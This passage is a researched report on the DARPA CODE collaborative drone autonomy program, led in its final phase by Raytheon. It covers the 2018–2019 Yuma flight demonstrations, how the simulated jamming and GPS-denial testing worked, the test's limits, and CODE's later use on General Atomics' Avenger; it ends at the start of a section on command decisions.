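# Raytheon and the DARPA CODE drone flight demonstrations of 2018–2019

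## The CODE program and how Raytheon came to lead its last phase

In February 2019, six small propeller drones took off one after another at the US Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and flew test missions as a team with simulated aircraft, while a test system imitated jamming of their radio links and GPS. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, reported that the drones still carried out their objectives (DARPA, 2019). A few months earlier, drones with the same software had flown against simulated air defenses at Yuma in a three-week series, which DARPA described in *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018).

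CODE, short for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, is the name of both the software and the DARPA program that produced it. A denied environment is an area where an opponent blocks radio communication, GPS or both. DARPA ran the program from 2014 to 2019. Several companies took part in the early stages, and the defense company Raytheon led the last stage.

### The problem DARPA set out

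DARPA explained in *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) that most military drones of the time each needed a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator to control them constantly, with support from many analysts, and that all of this work depended on a radio data link. The need for crews limited how many drones a force could fly, and an opponent could cut the data link by jamming it.

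DARPA later said that a drone that lost contact with its operators fell back on its last programmed mission. Such a drone can still fly to a fixed point, but it is much less useful against a missile launcher that has moved since takeoff. DARPA was focused on mobile targets, both on land and at sea.

DARPA asked industry for proposals in April 2014. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014), the agency wanted work in four areas: autonomy for a single aircraft in normal and abnormal conditions, autonomy for a whole team, an interface for one commander to follow and direct several aircraft, and an open software architecture to connect these parts. CODE was to be an affordable upgrade for drones the military already owned, rather than a new aircraft.

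DARPA called the central idea collaborative autonomy, the ability of several drones to share information, divide tasks and change plans among themselves under one person's supervision. The solicitation suggested that a drone with a long-range sensor could locate a target and guide a less capable drone towards it. It also suggested that several drones could identify an object by looking at it from different angles, help a damaged drone navigate, or protect one another by overwhelming an enemy's defenses. Jean-Charles Ledé, the program's first manager, compared the drones to wolves that "hunt in coordinated packs with minimal communication".

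A single mission commander gives the team its objectives and supervises it. DARPA wanted one commander to be able to control six or more drones at once. In its 2015 description, the drones would continually assess themselves and their surroundings and recommend actions to the commander, who would approve the actions, reject them or tell the team to collect more data. DARPA's program page, *CODE*, gave no number and described one commander directing all the drones a mission required. Because approval requires a working link, the drones also had to be able to continue the commander's plan if the link failed.

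That last requirement made CODE a program about autonomy and not just better remote control. In *The DARPA CODE White Force Network*, Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim (2017) defined a system as autonomous only if, at some point in its deployment, it has to devise and act on its own plan, without human support, in circumstances nobody anticipated. A human commander still sets its goals and is responsible for deploying it. They gave three reasons for wanting such a system: to save labor, to make better decisions than people do, and to get a decision when a human's would come too late. They wrote that CODE addressed the last of these, though DARPA's own announcements gave at least as much space to saving labor.

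The program used the title "mission commander" for two different jobs. One was commanding the CODE team. In the 2017 tests, the drones' flight crew also included a "Mission Commander", who shared responsibility with a pilot and a sensor operator for flying the aircraft safely.

### Phase 1: design and simulation

DARPA planned three phases from the start and expected to divide $14.3 million among contractors in the first, $15 million in the second and $25 million in the third, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported. Phase 1 ran from late 2014 into early 2016. It had one track for system integrators, the firms that would assemble a complete system, and another for firms developing individual technologies.

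Lockheed Martin and Leidos, another defense contractor, took part as integrators. Leidos won a $4.2 million contract in November 2014. Raytheon's part in Phase 1 is less well documented. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Keeps CODEing* describes the next round of awards as letting both Lockheed Martin and Raytheon continue their work, which implies that Raytheon was already involved.

The public record shows no flights in this phase. In DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016), Ledé said the phase had demonstrated "in simulation, the potential value" of collaborative autonomy. The teams had also chosen about 20 autonomous behaviors that they thought would most improve existing drones in denied environments, but DARPA did not list them.

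### Phase 2: Lockheed Martin against Raytheon

In June 2016 DARPA announced Phase 2 contracts for two system integrators, Lockheed Martin of Orlando, Florida, and Raytheon of Tucson, Arizona. Six smaller companies with Phase 1 contracts would work with them: Daniel H. Wagner Associates, Scientific Systems Company, Smart Information Flow Technologies, Soar Technology, SRI International, and Vencore Labs, which traded as Applied Communication Sciences.

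DARPA did not say which firm joined which team. Smart Information Flow Technologies and Soar Technology were probably on Lockheed Martin's team. *Lockheed Martin, Raytheon tackle DARPA project to enable cooperating UAVs* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2016) lists their home cities, Minneapolis and Ann Arbor, among the work sites for Lockheed Martin's contract. Raytheon's partners are harder to identify.

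Both teams had to build on open architectures, meaning that their software modules connected through standards the Army, Navy and Air Force already used. In principle, another company could then add a module, and the military could move the software to a different aircraft without rewriting it from scratch. DARPA planned to put only a first subset of the 20 behaviors into each team's software and to test them on one or two real drones together with several simulated ones.

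The flights took place in April and May 2017 at the Navy's test range at China Lake, California. Scheidt and colleagues reported that each company had two major test events and prepared a detailed test method for every capability the program required. Both teams flew the RQ-23 Tigershark, a light drone with a single pusher engine, with CODE hardware and software added. According to the text of a DARPA video, carried in GovConWire's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) Phase 2 Flight Tests*, each team flew two real drones together with four simulated ones. The drones navigated without GPS, flew in formation, changed formation, found and engaged ground targets, and adapted to the loss of team members and to unexpected threats.

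DARPA credited both teams with that same list, so the list does not distinguish them. Scheidt and colleagues wrote that data recorded in flight gave insight into the "relative performance of the two competing CODE designs", but they published none of it.

Scheidt and colleagues concluded that Phase 2 had demonstrated the capabilities drones need to operate effectively without communications or GPS. Ledé was more cautious in DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), saying that the flights had exceeded their objectives for setting up the test infrastructure and had shown "promising progress" towards the autonomy DARPA wanted. His account seems safer because the phase covered only some of the behaviors and flew two real aircraft at a time.

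### Phase 3: the choice of Raytheon

On January 8, 2018, DARPA announced that it had selected Raytheon "to complete the development of the CODE software". It did not say why it chose Raytheon over Lockheed Martin, and no later public explanation is known. The announcement also included no contract value or list of partners.

DARPA had said in June 2016 that any third phase would have a single team, so either Raytheon or Lockheed Martin was going to drop out however well both performed. Lockheed Martin's departure is therefore weak evidence that it performed poorly. DARPA evidently preferred what Raytheon offered, but it is unknown whether the reason was flight performance, price or something else.

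Ledé expected the last phase to involve more aircraft, more autonomy and harder scenarios than Phase 2. *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), DARPA's spending justification to Congress, gave more detail. During fiscal 2018, a single commander was to plan and run an entire mission, adding objectives and changing flight restrictions during it and authorizing attacks on simulated targets. The drones were to strike and jam together, search with cameras and passive radio receivers, merge their sightings of a target into one track, and assess the damage after an attack. A final demonstration in fiscal 2019 would use six real aircraft, with limited advance knowledge of where the opposing side was or how it would behave.

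A year later, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) listed the fiscal 2018 items as accomplished. The wording is nearly the same as in the plan, but in the past tense and with GPS denial added. This is an official statement that the work happened, but it includes no measurements of how well it went.

The phase ran behind the 2014 schedule, which had it starting in mid-2017 and finishing at the end of 2018. The program closed in spring 2019.

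### What leading the phase meant

DARPA called Raytheon the "program performer", its usual term for a contractor that carries out the research. Raytheon supplied the software and the autonomy algorithms for the Yuma flights. Some of the algorithms may have come from others, since DARPA reported in November 2018 that the version of CODE then in use included algorithms from unnamed third parties.

DARPA set the goals and managed the program. Ledé was in charge when the agency chose Raytheon, and Scott Wierzbanowski had taken over by the time of the November 2018 announcement. In DARPA's account of the February 2019 flights, Ledé, by then an adviser at the Air Force Research Laboratory, praises how easily the software moves from one vehicle to another. He had run the program, so this was not the outside opinion from a possible customer that his new position might suggest.

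The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), rather than Raytheon, built the White Force Network, the system used to test Raytheon's software. APL is a research center in Maryland that does much of its work for the military. In *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success*, the laboratory described its part as simulating the loss of communications and GPS, along with targets, threats and extra team members.

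The division of labor on the range was similar, at least in 2017. Scheidt and colleagues described a test conductor with overall responsibility, an operator for the White Force Network and a separate crew for the aircraft. The contractor's staff configured the CODE software and checked that it was running properly, but they were not supposed to tune it during a run to improve the result. DARPA has not published an equally detailed account of who did what at Yuma.

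The government, not Raytheon, owned the result. Wierzbanowski called CODE "a government-owned system", and by late 2018 DARPA had set up a government repository and a test laboratory for the algorithms in preparation for the Navy to take over. DARPA's announcements of the selection and of the Yuma flights quote officials from DARPA, the Air Force and the Navy, but nobody from Raytheon.

### What the program cost

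DARPA spent $28.8 million on CODE in fiscal 2017 and $30.1 million in fiscal 2018, according to its budget documents. As of March 2019, halfway through the fiscal year, it had budgeted $11.0 million for fiscal 2019, up from the $8.0 million it had requested a year earlier. Final spending for that year may differ. DARPA requested nothing for fiscal 2020 because the program was ending.

These totals are for the whole program, not just Raytheon, and add up to about $70 million over the three years. The fiscal 2017 money covers the period when Lockheed Martin was still competing, and the totals presumably also include test aircraft, range time and other support.

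The amount Raytheon earned does not appear to be public. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported $7.4 million for Lockheed Martin's Phase 2 contract and noted that DARPA had not specified Raytheon's amount. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave $11.7 million as the total investment in the program up to that point, but this looks like a misreading of the running total for Lockheed Martin's contract alone. Subtracting the $7.4 million leaves $4.3 million, almost exactly the size of Leidos's Phase 1 contract.

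The nearest guide to Phase 3 funding is the $25 million that DARPA planned in 2014, nearly four years before the award, to spend on all contractors. Contract records might show the actual figure. An Air Force Research Laboratory office in Ohio issued the Leidos award, according to SAM Daily's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2014), and it may have handled Raytheon's contracts too.

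## How real aircraft were tested against simulated jamming, targets and air defenses

At Yuma, real Tigersharks flew against simulated jamming and air defenses, and at least some of their targets were also simulated. APL's White Force Network produced the simulation by changing the information that reached CODE during flight. The strength of the flights as evidence therefore depends on how the network worked.

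The most detailed public account is the 2017 paper by Scheidt and colleagues. They wrote as insiders, since Lutz worked at APL and Sturim led flight testing for CODE. They describe the system that flew at China Lake in Phase 2 but give only plans for Phase 3, so some details may not apply to the Yuma flights.

### Why the tests mixed real and simulated forces

Jamming GPS around a drone that uses GPS to fly could cause a crash. An autonomous drone also reacts to opponents and others around it, and they react to it, so a thorough test may need hundreds or even thousands of independent actors. Scheidt and colleagues judged that using only real ones would probably be unsafe and too expensive. As an example, they asked whether a test of a drone's ability to avoid a college student in a hang glider should use an actual student and hang glider.

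A test run entirely on computers avoids these dangers, but they wrote that the final check of a system generally requires the real vehicle. CODE therefore used a mixture that the military calls live, virtual and constructive:

- **Live** means real aircraft in flight.
- **Virtual** means simulated aircraft running the actual CODE software.
- **Constructive** means computer-generated objects such as trucks, jammers and missile sites.

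Other programs use different definitions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines virtual components as simulated systems and environments, often with a person taking part.

Real and simulated objects are hard to combine in a flight test because a real camera cannot detect a truck that exists only in a computer. Test ranges had sometimes replaced the real sensor with a simulated one, but then the aircraft had trouble detecting real objects. The White Force Network instead sat between the aircraft's equipment and CODE, where it could alter or delete any data, command or radio message going into or out of CODE.

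### How the ground and the aircraft divided the work

The network extended an earlier APL system called TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments). *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes TACE flights at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. TACE ran a broad, simple simulation on the ground and a narrow, detailed one on the aircraft, and CODE later used the same basic division.

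In the CODE version, information went around a loop:

1. Each aircraft sent its position to the ground station by radio.
2. A ground program called the synthetic forces generator placed a copy of the aircraft in a simulated battle with jammers, vehicles and other drones, and worked out which of them could affect it.
3. The ground station sent the aircraft only the reports that mattered to it. If a drone's sensor had a range of one kilometer, for example, the station left out everything farther away.
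4. Software on the aircraft combined these reports with the drone's current position and the direction of its sensor, then changed the data going into CODE.
5. CODE chose what to do, and its commands passed back through the same software on their way to the autopilot.

The network had to insert simulated sensor and radio data more than 50 times a second. The data had to arrive within one decision cycle, the time CODE took to read its inputs and choose an action. If they arrived later, CODE might act on outdated battle data that no longer matched what the other aircraft had, and the test would be invalid.

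Neither the software on the aircraft nor the ground computers could have met this requirement alone. A camera on a swiveling mount can change its view very quickly, so software on the aircraft had to calculate what should be in view at that moment. But the aircraft's small processors could not simulate hundreds of interacting opponents, and the radio network was too slow for them to share the work. The ground computers could simulate the large battle because they used simpler models of motion.

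The radio link between the two halves favored speed over completeness. It could lose a message, but it would not deliver one late.

### Simulated radio jamming

The network simulated jamming by deleting messages after they reached a drone. The ground simulation calculated each jammer's range from its transmitter power and its position relative to the receiver. If a drone was within that range, the software on board intercepted incoming messages and deleted them before CODE could read them. It could also delay messages instead.

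The effect of the simulated jamming depended on the receiver's location, as it does with real jamming. A drone close to a jammer could therefore still send a message to another drone farther away but could not receive the reply. Drones could also fly in and out of range during a run, so CODE had to cope with intermittent contact.

The drones' radios kept working throughout the simulated jamming. Each Tigershark carried an added commercial radio that linked CODE to the other drones, the mission commander's station and the test system, called the White Force Network. Real jamming of that radio would have cut the aircraft off from the test system as well as from the other drones and the commander.

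### Simulated GPS loss

The network determined whether GPS was jammed from the straight-line distance between the drone and a simulated jammer. Within the jammer's range, CODE had to navigate as if it had only inertial sensors, which estimate position by tracking the aircraft's movements and accumulate small errors over time. The ground station calculated this drift, and software on the aircraft added it to the position that CODE received, making that position increasingly wrong. Scheidt and colleagues did not publish how large the errors became.

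For safety, the autopilot kept using the true GPS position, while CODE based its commands on a position that included a simulated error. A program called the command filter corrected the mismatch by subtracting that error from each command.

In an example with invented numbers, the network reports the aircraft's position to CODE as 150 m east of its true position, and this error stays the same during the flight. CODE orders the aircraft to fly to a point 1,000 m east of its true starting position.

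If GPS were really lost, the autopilot would have the same position error as CODE. When sent to 1,000 m, it would stop at 850 m because its position would read 1,000 m there. In the test, the autopilot still has the correct position, so an unchanged command would take the aircraft to the true 1,000 m point and the simulated GPS loss would have no effect on the flight. The command filter therefore subtracts 150 m and sends the aircraft to 850 m, where it would have stopped under real GPS loss, while CODE's data show it at 1,000 m.

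The subtraction also matters when CODE copes well. Suppose a target is at 850 m and the drone's camera correctly finds it 850 m ahead. CODE has been given a false position of 150 m for the drone, so it calculates that the target is at 1,000 m and orders the aircraft there. The filter subtracts 150 m from the order, and the aircraft reaches the target. Without the filter, it would fly 150 m too far, and CODE would appear to have failed because of a flaw in the test. Scheidt and colleagues gave this problem as the reason for the filter.

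### Simulated targets and losses

Under the plan for simulated targets, a ground-based model of the drone's sensor would calculate which simulated objects the drone could detect. The calculation would use the sensor's direction and performance and each object's location and visibility. The ground station would then send the identity and location of each detectable object to the drone, where the network would add the object to the list of real objects the drone had found.

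It would add simulated targets after automatic target recognition, in which software turns raw sensor data into individual targets. Adding a simulated truck earlier would have meant drawing it realistically into live video as the aircraft and camera moved.

The network could also hide real targets from CODE. If a simulated weapon "destroyed" a real truck, the drones' cameras would still detect the truck on the range. The ground station therefore sent the truck's identifier to each aircraft, where software deleted any later detections of the truck before they reached CODE. Testers could also simulate a missile shooting down a drone.

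Scheidt and colleagues called inserting simulated targets a feature for the next stage of CODE, but elsewhere they described the onboard software as if it could already do this. It is safest to assume the feature was not ready for the 2017 flights.

### The safety layer

In the 2017 tests, a pilot at a ground station could always fly each Tigershark over its normal control link, which was separate from the radio added for CODE. There were also two devices between CODE and the autopilot.

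A small computer called the watchdog checked every command from CODE against a list of permitted ones and blocked the rest, including any command to terminate the aircraft. It also translated permitted commands from a NATO standard format into the one the autopilot used, so the autopilot could not have followed a faulty command that bypassed the watchdog.

The other was a switch called the F-Box. It limited CODE's data traffic so that this traffic could not crowd out the messages needed for safe flight. It also monitored the normal control link and, if that link failed for longer than a set time, disconnected CODE from the aircraft so that the crew could follow the Tigershark's established procedures for regaining contact.

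"Lost communications" in these tests was therefore a condition imposed on the software while the pilot's link stayed up. A real failure of that link would have stopped CODE from controlling the aircraft, whereas in combat CODE is supposed to continue the mission when the link fails. This arrangement was a sensible precaution on a test range, and it did not help CODE make decisions, because the network still withheld the jammed messages. But the flights did not test what happens when nobody can take over the aircraft.

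### What is confirmed for Yuma

The public record confirms most of the simulated conditions at Yuma but not the machinery behind them.

| Feature | In the 2017 paper | At Yuma |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of communications | Used in flight | Yes, according to DARPA and Johns Hopkins APL |
| Loss of GPS | Used in flight | Yes, according to DARPA |
| Simulated teammates running CODE | Used in flight | Yes, according to DARPA and Johns Hopkins APL, though neither describes their software |
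| Simulated targets in the sensor data | Planned | Johns Hopkins APL confirms simulated targets but not how they reached CODE |
| Command filter | Described | No public confirmation |
| Watchdog and F-Box | Described | No public confirmation |
| More realistic GPS jamming calculations | Possible later addition | No public confirmation |

The safety layer probably remained in some form, since the same type of aircraft flew at Yuma. Johns Hopkins APL mentioned a test director's workstation with software switches for denying communications and GPS, so the director may have turned jamming on by hand in some runs, rather than having it depend on the distance from a simulated jammer.

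Later publications do not settle these questions. *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems* (D'Amico and Young, 2018) lists denying communications and GPS as the White Force Network's capabilities but does not mention targets. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) reports on TACE rather than CODE, but one of its tests, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, is relevant. Two small drones searched for a simulated ground vehicle, and the one that detected it sent the vehicle's location to the other. As the second drone approached, it came too close to the first, and TACE's watchdog sent them to separate holding points.

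The test showed that APL could make real drones cooperate against a simulated target. TACE and CODE used the name "watchdog" for different things. TACE's watchdog took control from the autonomy software when an aircraft broke a safety rule, while the one described for CODE filtered and translated commands.

### What this kind of test can and cannot show

A mixed test can show whether the software makes workable decisions on a real aircraft, with real flight delays and equipment faults. Some of the faults in 2017 were mundane. Scheidt and colleagues wrote that one of the biggest challenges was keeping operating systems, firewalls and network ports configured consistently as the mission computers changed. A purely simulated test could easily have missed this problem.

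In 2017 the network also recorded the position of every CODE aircraft relative to every active jammer. The team used this record to check that each aircraft had lost communications or GPS when it was supposed to, and could then compare it with the aircraft's movements and commands.

The tests provide much weaker evidence about the hardware, because the drones' radios and GPS receivers did not have to withstand interference and the autopilot never had to fly without GPS. Real interference is also more complicated than a rule based on distance. Marcea Ascencio of the Air Force's 775th Test Squadron said that the impact of losing GPS was "not black and white" and varied between technologies (Casem, 2019, *DT NAVFEST tests Air Force systems in GPS-denied environment*).

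The plan at Yuma was for the network to add simulated targets after the target recognition step, which would make the drones' job easier. If that happened, CODE received each target as a finished detection. Finding one would show that the drones could search an area and share what they found, but not that they could pick out a camouflaged missile launcher in a camera image.

The realism of the simulated air defenses depended on models that DARPA has not published. DARPA said it scaled the threats to suit the Tigershark, which is much slower than the aircraft it had in mind for CODE. This kept the contest fair, but the drones therefore did not face air defenses at full strength and speed. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends the Tigershark as a low-cost step between computer models and more complex test aircraft, and warns that results from a stand-in may not apply to the final aircraft.

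A handful of flights also cannot establish how often CODE would fail. Scheidt and colleagues argued that nobody can test such software exhaustively and that the usual statistical methods also work poorly, partly because a real enemy would study the drones and respond in ways the testers had not anticipated. Simulation can cover many more cases than flight tests. DARPA planned an independent simulation and analysis effort in fiscal 2019 to validate the final CODE software, but its results do not appear to be public.

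## What the aircraft did at Yuma, and what later flights add

DARPA publicly described two rounds of Phase 3 testing at Yuma: a three-week series in late 2018 and a final demonstration in February 2019. They are easy to confuse because both involved up to six real aircraft and the White Force Network.

### The late 2018 series

DARPA announced the 2018 series on November 19, 2018, without giving its exact dates. The three weeks included ground tests as well as flights, so the number of flying days is unknown. Up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft stood in for strike aircraft. A human mission commander gave them objectives, and the aircraft worked together to navigate, search, locate targets and engage them.

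Those figures are maximums. Some runs may have used fewer aircraft, and DARPA did not say whether all 30 ever operated at once.

Some targets were in the mission plan, while others appeared during the flight. A simulated integrated air defense system protected both. In a real system, radars and missile launchers share information, so a radar that detects a drone can alert a distant launcher. DARPA did not say how many launchers the simulation contained or how many drones it "shot down".

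Wierzbanowski, the program manager, said the scenarios were harder than earlier ones because the drones had to do without both communications and GPS "for extended periods". Inertial navigation drifts further the longer GPS is missing, and the commander's plan gets more out of date the longer the drones are out of contact. Half an hour of jamming would therefore be a much harder test than thirty seconds, but DARPA gave no durations.

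DARPA named neither Raytheon nor the Tigershark in the November announcement. Raytheon was almost certainly involved, since it alone led Phase 3. It is reasonable to guess that the aircraft was the Tigershark, because it flew in the 2017 tests and again in February 2019.

### The February 2019 demonstration

DARPA called the February flights the program's capstone. Six Tigersharks carrying sensors took off, and the mission team followed them on a map from a small operations center beside the runway. During four demonstration runs, the team switched on various simulated targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA's account describes one February morning, but it is unclear whether all four runs took place that day.

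DARPA had planned to give the drones little advance knowledge of the opposing side, but its account of the flights does not confirm that this happened. If Raytheon's engineers knew where the simulated threats would be, they could have prepared the software for that layout, and the result would be less impressive.

DARPA and Johns Hopkins APL also give different numbers of simulated aircraft for February. DARPA counted as many as 14, while APL counted 24 "synthetic team members". They may have counted different things, but it seems more likely that APL's number came from the 2018 series, for which DARPA had also given 24. APL's description of how the drones behaved in February repeats DARPA's November description almost word for word, so its writer probably had the earlier announcement at hand. Fourteen is therefore the safer figure for February, and APL's description adds little independent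 support to DARPA's.

### How the drones behaved without contact

Before CODE, each drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission separately, whatever was happening to the others.

At Yuma, the drones began under the mission commander's supervision. When jamming weakened or cut the link, DARPA reported, they "retained mission plan intent", meaning they kept the commander's objectives but could change how they pursued them. They shared information, divided the objectives among themselves and reacted together to threats.

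DARPA has not published a step-by-step account of any run, but an invented example shows how CODE differs from the older practice. A commander sends four drones to search a valley for a missile launcher, assigns each a quarter of it, and then loses contact with them. The enemy shoots down one drone and switches on a new radar. Under the older practice, the three surviving drones fly their programmed routes. Nobody searches the lost drone's quarter, and one of the routes may lead straight past the radar. With CODE, the drone that detects the radar sends the radar's location to the other two, and all three plan new routes around it and divide up the unsearched quarter.

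This teamwork needs some communication among the drones. DARPA wrote of "minimal communication", and Wierzbanowski said the tests built on earlier work on collaborative sensing over low-bandwidth links. "Communications denied" therefore probably meant that the drones lost all contact with the commander but could still sometimes exchange short messages with one another. A completely isolated drone could continue with the plan but could not learn what the others had found. DARPA did not say how often drones became isolated or how well they performed when they did.

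Less is known about how the drones performed without GPS. DARPA reported that they met their objectives without it, but gave no figure for how far their estimated positions drifted or how close they came to their targets.

### Play-based tactics

Ledé, CODE's former manager, told DARPA that the concept behind the software was "play-based tactics", which made it relatively easy to create new tactics from one mission to the next. He did not define the term, but it presumably comes from team sports, where a play is a planned set of moves that a coach or captain can call.

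A play for drones might have two aircraft approach a radar from different sides while a third jams it. Engineers would write the pattern in advance. During the mission, the software would assign each drone a part based on its position and equipment, and would plan the routes. If the enemy shot down the jamming drone, the software could give its part to another drone with a jammer.

On this reading, CODE adapted prepared tactics to the situation rather than inventing them from scratch. Such a system is easier to build and easier for a commander to predict, but an enemy might do something that no play covers. DARPA has not published a list of the plays, so it is unclear how many of them the Yuma runs used.

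### The functions DARPA reported for fiscal 2018

DARPA's 2019 report to Congress gives more detail on what the software could do. The fiscal 2018 accomplishments it lists include team attacks, jamming, searching with passive radio receivers, and combining sightings.

A passive receiver detects an enemy's radar or radio signals without transmitting anything that could give the drone away. One receiver usually gives only the direction of a transmitter, so several drones in different places can locate it better. Combining sightings, or track fusion, means working out whether two drones have detected the same truck or two different ones. Losing GPS makes this harder because drones with different errors in their own positions will place the same truck at different points.

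These accomplishments may predate the late 2018 series, since fiscal 2018 ended on September 30 and DARPA announced the series in mid-November. DARPA also told Congress that it had validated major software releases "in flight" that fiscal year, so either the Yuma series began before October or DARPA made other flights in 2018 that it did not announce.

The report also credits the program with integrating software modules that others had developed independently, using a published CODE toolkit.

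### The missing results

DARPA reported that the drones "successfully carried out mission objectives" in February. It does not appear to have published how many objectives they attempted or achieved, how many targets they missed, or what went wrong, either for February or for the 2018 series. The results of the independent validation also appear to be unpublished.

There are also no published comparison runs of the same mission with drones that went back to their programmed routes, or with a separate pilot for each drone, so it is impossible to say how much CODE helped. If the simulated defenses were weak, drones without CODE might have got through as well.

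There is a fuller record of another DARPA drone program from the same period, Fast Lightweight Autonomy, which ran from 2015 to 2018 and developed small drones that could fly through buildings and woods without GPS or a human operator. *Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025) describes the program's first phase, which tested three teams in four experiments. A run counted as reaching the goal only if three cameras showed the drone within about 12 meters of it. Testers moved obstacles between runs in the first experiment so that teams could not fit their software to one course, and a human pilot flew a similar drone for comparison.

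The teams made 812 attempts in all. In the third experiment, drones reached the goal in 91 of 253 runs, and in 38 of those they also returned to the start. Although 85% of the runs failed to finish the course, DARPA could truthfully have announced that the experiment met the program's target of autonomous flight at 20 meters per second.

CODE's announcements could leave out failures in the same way. CODE may not have failed as often, though, since dodging trees at close range is very different from flying in open sky. CODE also involved combat tactics, which DARPA had more reason to keep secret. The Fast Lightweight Autonomy paper came out seven years after that program ended, so some data from CODE may still appear.

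### Whether a slow drone was a fair stand-in

DARPA acknowledged that the Tigershark used in the Yuma tests had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the agency planned to equip with CODE. Software that makes good decisions on a slow drone might make them too late on a fast one.

DARPA answered that it had scaled the simulated threats to match the drones' lower speed. To use invented numbers, if a missile site appears 10 km ahead of a jet flying at 250 meters per second, the jet reaches it in 40 seconds. A drone flying at 25 meters per second would take 400 seconds, which makes the problem much easier. If the testers place the site only 1 km ahead, the drone also has 40 seconds, and CODE has to decide as quickly as it would on the jet.

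Scaling can therefore deal with much of the objection, but it cannot make a slow drone handle like a jet. At the same bank angle, an aircraft flying ten times as fast takes ten times as long to turn around and has a hundred times the turning radius. A plan that is easy for a Tigershark might be impossible for a faster aircraft, and the best way to find out was to test CODE on one.

### The handover to the Navy

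That became possible after DARPA handed over the software. DARPA said in March 2019 that Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which develops and buys the Navy's aircraft, would take ownership of CODE when the program closed. Stephen Kracinovich, director of autonomy strategy at one of NAVAIR's research centers, said the aim was to make CODE available to the whole Department of Defense. If the Army wanted it, for example, the Navy would provide the software and a development environment that already had the necessary security measures.

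According to The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission*, NAVAIR took full ownership later in 2019, and the Navy was managing CODE when General Atomics announced its first flight with the software in December 2020. There seems to be no public record of the Navy flying CODE on its own aircraft after the handover. The Navy's known role was to keep the software and make it available to others.

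### The Avenger flights

General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper drones, flew CODE on its jet-powered Avenger drone. On October 28, 2020, CODE controlled the Avenger's maneuvers for more than two hours without ordinary pilot input, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Demonstrates Government-Supplied Code Autonomy Engine* (2020). An operator with a small commercial computer set the objectives, and CODE coordinated the Avenger and five simulated aircraft as they searched for other aircraft.

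CODE's original targets were on land and at sea, so General Atomics had to add the behaviors for an air search. That work is some evidence for DARPA's claim that other organizations could move CODE to new aircraft and extend it.

The second flight, on January 28, 2022, again combined one real Avenger with five simulated ones. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Pairs Avenger with Virtual UAS to Demo Autonomous Search and Follow* (2022) describes a two-hour search that used simulated infrared sensors to look for a simulated enemy aircraft. When the enemy entered the search area, a machine-learning algorithm selected an Avenger to leave the search and follow it. This resembles the division of tasks at Yuma, but General Atomics did not say whether the algorithm was part of CODE.

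CODE played a smaller part in the flight of September 12, 2022. An AI pilot trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, flew the Avenger for nearly 30 minutes and changed its path to avoid adversaries, using tracks from a real Lockheed Martin infrared sensor. General Atomics' *Live Fused Tracks for Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path* (2022) credits CODE and a government messaging standard with letting the AI pilot and the sensor communicate. The flight is stronger evidence that CODE was useful for connecting other companies' software than that it made good decisions itself.

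The Avenger flights partly answer the objection about speed by showing that CODE could control a jet for hours, at least on a search mission. But each flight had only one real aircraft, so none tested whether several fast drones could keep clear of one another and share data over real radio links while moving as a team. General Atomics also did not mention jamming or GPS loss in its accounts of the three flights. The Yuma tests had several real aircraft and simulated jamming, but the drones were slow. No public test appears to have combined several real aircraft, high speed and denied communications.

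All three accounts are also company announcements, written partly to sell drones, and like DARPA's, they contain no success rates. Still, General Atomics said the September 2022 flight was one of a series it paid for from its own research budget. The company would probably not have kept using CODE for two years if the software had been very hard to work with.

### Whether CODE is still in use

The September 2022 flight is the latest known to have used CODE by name. General Atomics has since flown the Avenger with other government software. Some of it may be CODE under a new name, but that is an assumption.

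The best candidate is a flight on November 2, 2023. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Uses Autonomy to Close F2T2EA Engagement Chain* (2024) describes a "government-furnished autonomy core" that coordinated software from several providers, including Scientific Systems Company, which had worked on CODE, and a NAVAIR team called ARCANE. But General Atomics did not say that the core came from CODE.

There were other possible origins. The Air Force had developed its own autonomy software in a program called Skyborg, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that this software flew two Avengers together in October 2021. CODE and Skyborg are easy to confuse because General Atomics had presented its 2020 CODE flight as a trial of the abilities sought for Skyborg. HigherGov, a site that compiles government spending data, summarizes ARCANE as an extension of the Navy's Common Control System and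 does not mention CODE.

The connection to CODE is no clearer for flights in 2025 and 2026. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Flies Government Reference Autonomy Stack at Orange Flag 25-1* (2025) reports that the Avenger flew with a government "reference autonomy stack" in February 2025. The company's *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026) describes a flight a year later with a government "Autonomy Start Kit". General Atomics did not connect either to CODE.

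The Navy has flown newer commercial software. NAVAIR (2026) described a demonstration in which two jet-powered target drones flew with Shield AI's Hivemind software. A simulated F/A-18 fighter directed the drones as they defended patrol areas against simulated aircraft.

CODE is therefore probably no longer used as a complete system, although the Navy may still keep the software and parts of it may survive in newer programs. The Navy or General Atomics could settle much of the question by saying where the 2023 autonomy core came from.

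## What the single commander decided and what the aircraft decided

In the CODE tests, the mission commander set the objectives, and the software assigned each aircraft its tasks and route. It is much less clear who decided to attack a target when jamming cut the aircraft off from the commander.

### How one person directed the team

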